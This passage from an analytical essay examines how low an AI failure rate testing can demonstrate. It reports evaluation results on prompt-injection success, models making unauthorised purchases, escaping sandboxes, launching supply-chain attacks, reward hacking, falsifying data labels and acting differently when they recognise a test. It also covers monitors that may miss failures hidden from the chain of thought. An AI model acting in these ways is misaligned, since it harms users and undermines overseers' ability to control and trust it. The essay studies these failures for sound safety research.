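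Anthropic measured 2.0% for 15 attempts, not 3.0%. Rounding cannot account for the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. With more attempts, the formula becomes much less accurate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a longer series for an older model, which the table compares with the formula:

| Attempts | Formula | Measured |
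|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula treats every scenario as equally easy to attack. If attackers could instead never succeed in 37% of the scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% worked 7.5% of the time, the rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly as measured. Other combinations of scenario difficulty could fit these three rates equally well.

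If p is the average rate across scenarios and attempts are independent within each scenario, the formula gives an upper limit. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and then the formula would understate the risk. The only reliable approach is to measure the success rate at the number of attempts that matters. For Opus 4.6 with the graphical interface, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

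### Deceptive and unauthorised actions

Models can also fail without an attacker. OpenAI gave its models office tasks involving email, sales and project management software. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish. OpenAI counted outcomes such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak as failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. When the models also received OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for approval, as they do by default for users, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

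To get closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. In each replay, the model was given the earlier conversation and wrote a new final turn, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor graded the turn for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%).

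Astra also received a grade of 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks, often for milder faults such as overstating its success. Its failure rate in the same set of replays is therefore 0.06% or nearly 14%, depending on how serious a fault must be to count. Each trial was a single turn. If turns failed independently at 0.063%, a 100-turn job would have about a 6% chance of at least one serious flag.

The monitor could also have missed some failures, because it judged misalignment from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's failures for that reason, the comparison would overstate the improvement.

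Two tests of whether models stay within the limits of a hacking exercise ranked GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in opposite order. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking problems and planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in the surrounding system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute simulated a hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and looked for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set. OpenAI's standard safeguards were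 off, and the models could not reach any real system.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the failure rate in AISI's test. OpenAI's system card includes an earlier set of results in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced its actions.

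Some agents have attacked real targets. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 distinct unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a separate cyber evaluation. AISI knew of no real-world harm. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the model developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. The 19 actions can't be read as a failure rate because one run can contain several.

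Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39%.

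Another form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. In Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores, and it still covers only 25 scenarios.

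Low failure rates in these tests are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% to 50.6% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 also mentioned possible testing more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

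### Errors on ordinary tasks

Ordinary mistakes are still much more common than the rarest safety failures. When Anthropic tested whether models could find known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4% of 1,829 published flaws, or about 190. Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% with its safeguards disabled. Failure is unusually clear in this test because the testers already know which flaw the model should find.

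Many tasks have no such answer key. On HealthBench Professional, which tests medical answers for clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after OpenAI adjusted for answer length, and 68.2 before. Graders award points for meeting a list of criteria, so 64.7 does not mean that 35.3% of the answers were wrong. Calculating a failure rate would require deciding how many points an acceptable answer needs.

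Task length matters as well. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a given probability. It reports horizons for 50% and 80% success. A simple model shows why the second must be shorter. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, and let h be the 50% horizon. The model then completes a task of length t with probability

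2^(-t/h).

Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. A system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, a 99% horizon of just under nine minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds. These figures are illustrations, not METR's measurements. If a system fails some tasks however short they are, its horizons at high reliability will be shorter still, and it may not reach 99.9% at any task length.

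### The lowest reported rates

Even the lowest non-zero failure rates in these tests are far above what a cryptographer would accept. The table shows some of these rates as powers of two.

| Model and failure | Failures in trials | Rate | Power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, direct prompt injection | Percentage only | 0.01% | 2^-13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct prompt injection | Percentage only | 0.05% | 2^-11.0 |
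| GPT-6 Astra, serious flag in a coding task | 34 in 54,218 | 0.063% | 2^-10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, falsified data labels | 17 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 2^-9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | Percentage only | 0.2% | 2^-9.0 |

In direct prompt injection, a user tries to override a developer's instructions to the model. Both figures for it come from OpenAI's automated tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red broke nearly every model up to GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI then used its attacks to train later models. The 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore the success rate of an attacker that the model had been trained against. People using different methods might succeed more often. For indirect injection, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against the same model in at least a fifth of cases within 15 attempts.

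Some tests found no failures. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 of Apollo's control runs, in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. In OpenAI's 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor gave no turn a grade of 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. This test had the most trials of any that found no failures, but the true probability could still be well above zero. The result also depends on whether the monitor can detect such a plan from a single turn.

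## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure probability p, but cannot show that p is zero. The limit depends on the number of trials and on how much risk of a wrong claim the tester accepts.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on every trial and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 - p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. The tester wants to claim that p is below some bound. The error of the claim, δ (delta), is the largest acceptable chance that a model at or above the bound passes every trial anyway. With p set to the bound, n must therefore be large enough that

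(1 - p)^n ≤ δ.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 - p is almost exactly -p, which gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

A common choice is δ = 5%, or 95% confidence. Then ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the classic discussion. They stressed that observing no events does not show that the risk is zero, which matters in medicine when a complication has not yet occurred.

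The last column of the table assumes that a tester can run 2.5 billion trials a day, a volume of messages that only a very large chatbot service would handle.

| Bound on p | Trials without failure (δ = 5%) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.01 seconds |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 1.7 minutes |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 1.2 days |
| 2^-128 | 1.0 × 10^39 | 1.1 × 10^27 years |

Some perfect scores that AI companies have published support only modest claims under this rule, even if every trial was independent and correctly graded.

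| Test without failures | Trials | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, prompt injection in browser scenarios | 129 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, attacks in a restricted coding environment | 200 | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, false data labels after a warning about harm | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| GPT-6 Astra, turns that formed part of a misaligned plan | 54,218 | 0.0055% |

The lowest of these bounds is about one in 18,000, or 2^-14.1.

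Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to eight public sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time would still have a 59.4% chance of giving none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set. Ruling out a rate of 1%, however, takes only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. Because such benchmarks are large enough to test for common failures, though far too small for rare ones, Kaur rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

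### Confidence is cheap

Both p and δ are small probabilities, but they affect the number of trials very differently. The tester divides by p, so a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. The error δ enters only through a logarithm. For a bound of 10^-6, the requirement is:

| Error of the claim (δ) | Trials without failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 million |
| 1% | 4.6 million |
| 2^-128 | 88.7 million |

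Raising confidence from 95% to a cryptographic level takes about 30 times as many trials. Lowering the bound on the failure rate p from 10^-6 to 2^-128 would take about 3 × 10^32 times as many.

A tester who sees no failures in 89 million trials could therefore claim, with a calculated error probability of 2^-128, that a model fails less than once in a million trials. The model could still fail almost that often. The calculation also assumes that the testing was sound, and even a small chance that a bug in the grading software hid failures would far outweigh 2^-128.

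Raising confidence takes relatively few extra trials, which helps a tester who wants to rule out many kinds of failure at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes separate limits for errors in amounts, identifiers, currencies and other critical fields, and divides the total error of the claim among them. With 100 failure conditions and a total error of 5%, each condition gets a δ of 0.05%. The required number of trials then rises from 3.0/p to 7.6/p, and the tester can use the same trials for every condition if each trial checks all the conditions.

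### When some trials fail

If a model fails in 10 of 122 runs, its measured failure rate is 8.2%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, gives the range of true failure probabilities p compatible with this count. The lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which 10 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the p at which 10 or fewer would have that probability. Here the interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many runs.

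Larger tests give narrower intervals. OpenAI's 54,218 replayed tasks produced 34 serious flags, which gives an interval of 0.043% to 0.088%. Readers can calculate such an interval only if the developer publishes both numbers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

A test with one failure in n trials still bounds the failure rate, but the 95% upper bound rises from 3.0/n to about 4.7/n. The tester would have needed about 58% more trials to support the same claim.

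Comparing two models takes much more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Ten billion hours

Software engineers met this problem decades before chatbots. Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 during a ten-hour mission, a requirement of the kind that engineers set for aircraft controls. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour and the mean time to failure is μ, then

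1 - e^(-10/μ) = 10^-9,

which makes μ about 10^10 hours. Testers who run n copies at once and stop after r failures can expect the test to take μ × r/n hours. For one copy and one failure this is 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is 114 years.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because one failure gives very little information. In one of the paper's examples, a test that ended at the first failure would, more than half the time, accept a system ten times worse than required. Waiting for three failures reduces this chance to about 1% or 2%, but the test with 10,000 copies then takes 342 years. Butler and Finelli thought that testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

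They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

### What a clean record predicts

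Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has not failed so far will keep working. They used a probability distribution to describe an observer's beliefs about the program's unknown failure rate per hour, λ. In their model, an observer with no prior knowledge considers all values of λ equally likely. A program with rate λ survives a test of t0 hours with probability e^(-λ t0), so a test without failures leads the observer to consider high values of λ less likely. The observer's distribution becomes t0 × e^(-λ t0).

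The chance that the program survives another t hours is the average of e^(-λt) over that distribution:

∫ e^(-λt) × t0 × e^(-λ t0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t).

A program that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who wants even odds of 10^9 hours without failure must already have seen 10^9. Counting trials instead of hours gives almost the same result, so Astra's 54,218 turns without a top grade would give it roughly even odds of another 54,218 without one.

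The same assumptions give the rule of three. After a test of length t0 with no failures, the observer's probability that λ exceeds 3/t0 is e^-3, or about 5%.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that their ignorant observer is unrealistic, since real observers usually know something about a program in advance. They therefore worked out what prior beliefs would justify even odds that a program will run for 10^6 hours without failing, after it has passed a test of only 10^3 hours. In their examples, the observer had to give the program a 46% to 50% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test added almost nothing to the observer's confidence.

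That result depends on the assumed family of distributions. Suppose an observer gives a program a 1% chance of being perfect, and otherwise considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability that the program is perfect rises to 99%, because the trials rule out programs that fail often. If the alternative to perfection is a program that fails once in a million trials, the same 10,000 trials raise the probability of perfection only from 1% to 1.01%. For a language model that accepts any text, the second comparison is closer to the one a tester has to make.

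### Does the argument apply to language models?

Butler and Finelli's enormous test times come partly from the speed of the systems they studied. Flight-control software may process ten inputs a second, or 360,000 during a ten-hour mission, so the chance of failure on each input has to be below about 3 × 10^-15. A slower system has fewer chances to fail. If it receives K inputs per hour during a mission of t hours, may fail with probability P, and takes R hours to test on one input, then

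expected test time = R × K × t / P.

With P = 10^-9, a ten-hour mission and a test time of 0.1 seconds per input, Butler and Finelli calculated:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testing becomes feasible for the failure rates at the bottom of the table. They warned that these times are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer over each input and testers also have to check the answers.

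A chatbot is closer to these slow systems than to an autopilot. A user might send a few messages an hour, and the developer can treat each message or conversation as a trial. Developers can also run thousands of copies in parallel without building a separate computer for each. A large company could easily generate the three million short answers needed for a bound of 10^-6. Generating the three billion needed for 10^-9 would take the full capacity of the service imagined above for a little over a day. Agents are harder to test because their tasks take longer. If each task lasts an hour, a million agents working in parallel would need 125 days to complete three billion tasks.

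Checking the answers is a much bigger problem. If a person spends one minute on each, grading three million answers takes about 25 years of full-time work, and three billion would take 25,000 years. For conventional software, a program can sometimes check the answers instead. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated system that tested a control algorithm on 320 cases per second on one processor core. At that speed, the 4.61 million tests without a failure needed to support a bound of 10^-6 with 99% confidence take about four hours. The program that calculated the correct answers took up most of the time, and without it the system could run about a million cases per second.

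Parallel testing removes Butler and Finelli's time barrier for failure rates of 10^-6, and perhaps 10^-9 for short answers, but only if testers can trust the grades. Few language-model tasks come with a program that grades answers reliably. Demonstrating a failure rate of 2^-128 would take too many trials even with parallel testing and trustworthy grades.

### Errors by the grader

Developers often use another language model as the judge. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is

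FPR + (TPR - FPR) × p.

A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 1% of a perfect model's answers and 1.000089% of the answers of a model that fails once in a million, so false alarms would hide the difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives the failure rate at which false alarms and missed failures cancel out, which is about 9% for this judge. The share of answers flagged is higher than the true failure rate below that point and lower above it.

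Testers can rearrange the formula to estimate p, but they first need the judge's error rates, which they usually get by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison limits the precision of the result. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited test answers, the tester needs about 200 human-labelled examples to get a confidence interval for accuracy narrower than ten percentage points.

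Correcting for judge errors works at ordinary failure rates. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), tests on raw judge scores reported false differences between models too often, while corrected tests did so close to the intended 5% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to certify that a failure rate is below a threshold while allowing for uncertainty about the judge. One of its simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a threshold of 25%.

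This approach scales badly to a threshold of 10^-6. By their formula, with the judge that has a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR, even a perfect model would have only about an even chance of passing unless people had labelled some 34 billion acceptable answers to measure the FPR. Having people grade three million answers directly would take far less work.

A more practical approach is to have people check only the answers that the judge flags. In a test of three million answers, a 1% FPR would give them about 30,000 to review. This removes the false alarms but leaves the failures that the judge missed undetected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer transaction agents that recognised only around a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a judge gives no information about the true rate without independent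 human data.

If testers knew that a judge caught exactly 20% of failures, they could replace the bound of 3/n with 15/n. But the judge's TPR may differ between kinds of failure, and if it never recognises one kind, no number of trials will reveal those failures. Measuring the TPR also requires real failures, and three million answers from a model with p = 10^-6 would contain about three. Testers can plant failures, but these may be easier to spot than the ones a model produces.

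Software can check for some failures. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses the rate of software-verifiable violations as a lower bound on the true rate. A judge that tends to flag too many violations assesses the remaining cases.

### Whether the inputs represent real use

The rule of three bounds p only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the inputs in future use must have an identical distribution, not just a similar one. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The records of past use would probably not include that combination. If a new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time, even if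 it has a long record without failures.

Let w be the share of real use that consists of inputs of a kind missing from the test. If the test represents everything else, n clean trials support only

p ≤ 3/n + w,

because the model might fail on every input of the missing kind. To claim a bound near 10^-6, the tester has to know that w is below one in a million. More trials from the same source do not reduce w. For a chatbot with users in many languages, whose requests change with the news, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that.

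Kaur compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity scale, prompts within the test sets scored about 0.18 with each other and about 0.06 with the real queries. The difference is partly intentional, since the test prompts are meant to imitate attacks and most users are not attackers. But nobody knows how well the prompts represent real attacks, because Kaur found no large public collection of attack traffic for comparison.

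### Trials that are not independent

Test authors often write one prompt and produce many variations of it. Suppose three million prompts come from 30,000 templates with 100 variations each. If the variations of a template always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30,000 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 10^-6 to 10^-4.

Dependence is usually weaker than this. Statisticians approximate its effect by dividing n by

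1 + (m - 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. In one of Kaur's examples, with 25 prompts per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean run on 520 such prompts would support a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response. Sampling each prompt only once can also mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for about 7.5% of prompts, the verdict on a single response from the small model Llama 3.1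 8B differed from the majority verdict on 20 responses.

Agents can also carry information from one task to the next. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) discusses a customer with records of about 10^8 failure-free hours for an operating system, nominally enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10^-7 per hour. He concludes that this claim is close to impossible to justify, because the system's behaviour depends on every input since it started, and the same sequence of inputs is very unlikely to occur twice. An agent with a long memory presents a similar difficulty unless testers reset it before each task.

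If an expert attacker sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. That trial can still be very informative. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds that far between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But testers can know the 90% figure only by first trying the campaign on models they know are unsafe. A failed campaign is evidence that a model lacks a particular weakness, but it does not measure p in ordinary use.

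### Recognised tests and new versions

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In many of Apollo Research's samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Testers can't fix this by discarding those samples, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. If a model follows a different policy whenever it detects a test, the trials in which it detects one are evidence only about that policy. Kaur argues that extra trials then add little, because the model's one choice of policy limits what all the trials together can reveal.

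A record of failure-free trials also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make a program. They see only one way to gain confidence in a repair, which is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on any input, and OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had got worse in the models that followed Astra. A developer can treat the old version's record as a reason for optimism, but has to restart the count of failure-free trials after each update, including changes to the model's instructions or tools that affect its answers.

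A service that handles 2.5 billion messages a day could in principle collect 75 billion trials in a month, enough to bound the failure rate at 4 × 10^-11 if it detected every failure and found none. But those trials would come from real users after release, and until then the developer has only its own tests of the new version.

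## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

A million tests of a new model will almost certainly show no failures whether the true failure probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20, so counting failures cannot distinguish the two cases. Rare-event estimation tries to distinguish them using information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out, such as how close the model came to failing. Several of the methods come from physics, where researchers use them in simulations of molecules and particles. Researchers have so far checked them with language models on events no rarer than about one in a billion.

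### A test problem with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the task for language models. Given a precisely specified input distribution and a yes-or-no rule about the model's output, the task is to estimate how likely a random input is to produce a yes. In their experiments, the rule is whether the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and always outputs the token with the highest one, so all the randomness comes from the input.

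"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish word fragments and pieces of Python code. To find the true probabilities, each model was run on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind, and up to 256 target tokens were picked with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method then got only about 2^16 (65,536) runs. In that many runs, direct sampling would produce even the most common of these tokens less than once on average.

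The researchers used harmless target tokens as stand-ins for failures because this let them check the answers. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could easily filter it out.

### Sampling from a different distribution

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then corrects for having done so. Let D(x) be the probability of input x in the original distribution and G(x) its probability in the new one. As before, F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

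p = average of F(x) × D(x)/G(x), with x drawn at random from G.

The ratio D(x)/G(x) is the weight of the input x. If the tester makes an input a thousand times more common, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

As a small example, suppose an input consists of three tokens, each drawn from 100 equally likely ones, and the model fails only on "red red red". The failure probability is 0.01^3, or 10^-6, so a test of 1,000 ordinary inputs would almost certainly show no failures. The tester now draws "red" half of the time at each position. The failing input then comes up with probability 0.5^3, or one in eight, and its weight is 10^-6 / 0.125 = 8 × 10^-6. If the tester sees 120 failures in 1,000 inputs, the estimate is

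120 × 8 × 10^-6 / 1,000 = 9.6 × 10^-7,

which is very close to the true value.

This worked because the tester knew which token to favour. Suppose the model also fails on "blue blue blue", so that p is 2 × 10^-6, and the tester spreads the other half of the probability evenly over the remaining 99 tokens. The second failure then appears about once in 8 million inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly miss it, and the tester would report half the true probability with no sign of a problem. The method is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions equals p. In the rare run that included "blue blue blue", the estimate would be about 0.008, thousands of times too high.

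Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing the new distribution. One treats each input position separately and makes a token more likely the more it tends to raise the target token's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the logit, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

Both methods depend on finding inputs that produce the target, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability is easy to estimate as 2^-256 by treating the hash as random.

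### Recombining internal activations

Wu and Hilton therefore also looked for methods that work without a failing input. Their quadratic logit decomposition uses the model's last internal activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates its logits. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations each time.
2. Rescale them so that the different directions are uncorrelated and vary equally.
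3. Find the shortest change from the average activations that would make the model output the target token, and note its direction.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, including those from different runs, and calculate the share of combinations that would produce the target token.

The n real runs yield n^2 combinations, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 runs. A sorting trick lets the computer count the successful combinations without checking each one.

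Suppose the target appears only when a is unusually high and b is of a suitable kind, and each condition holds in 1% of runs. If the conditions are independent, the target's probability is 10^-4. A tester with 1,000 runs would expect to see the target only 0.1 times, but would have about ten suitable values of a and ten of b. Pairing every a with every b gives a million pairs, about 100 of which produce the target, so the estimate is the correct 10^-4.

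The weak point is the assumption that a and b are independent. The true probability would be 1% if the two conditions always occurred together and zero if they never did. The rescaling in the second step makes the parts uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, especially at their extremes.

The number of runs saved also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. In the best case, the method needs about p^(-1/2) runs to get a positive estimate, or 32,000 for an event with probability 10^-9. If one part has twice the influence of the other, the method needs about p^(-5/9) runs, or 100,000. If only one part matters, it needs a billion, as many as direct sampling.

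Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

loss = p/q - ln(p/q) - 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average losses.

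| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best-fitting number for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had a clear advantage on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The estimates are still rough. A method that overestimated every probability elevenfold would get a loss of 1.48, while the uninformative constant did as badly as a 36-fold overestimate. When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more runs, it stopped improving before it matched the accuracy of importance sampling, so it was limited by the independence assumption rather than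 a lack of data.

They still considered such methods worth developing. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training on failing inputs that someone has found. Training against an estimate from internal activations could in principle reduce failures that no search has found.

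### Dividing a rare event into stages

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let s be a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing, and let L1, L2 and so on be increasing levels of s, with failure at the last level, LK. Then

p = Pr[s ≥ L1] × Pr[s ≥ L2, given s ≥ L1] × ... × Pr[s ≥ LK, given s ≥ L(K-1)].

Nine stages with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 10^-9. A tester might start with 1,000 random points, set L1 so that 100 of them score above it, and discard the other 900. The tester copies the survivors until there are 1,000 points again and moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below L1. This spreads the copies over the region above L1. The tester then sets L2 and repeats the process.

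If the random steps mixed the copies perfectly, nine such stages would estimate a probability of 10^-9 with a standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision. Splitting needs 9,000 points, although each point may require many steps.

This method is awkward to apply to text because one word can't change gradually into another. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore applied it to a model's internal activations, which can change gradually. Their score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score reaches zero. They used the same three models, eight kinds of input and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton.

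Taking random steps through activations requires a formula for how likely each set of activations is, and nobody has one for a trained model. Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but gives extreme values more probability. In tuning, a bell curve gave errors about five times as large. Even with the Student-t distribution, the procedure may reach activations that no text produces, and a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates, most visibly for hexadecimal inputs.

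They compared the methods without the correction that Wu and Hilton had fitted to known probabilities, since a developer facing a truly rare failure would not have those probabilities. For this they designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The ranking depended on that penalty:

- With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model.
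- With much heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better than splitting.

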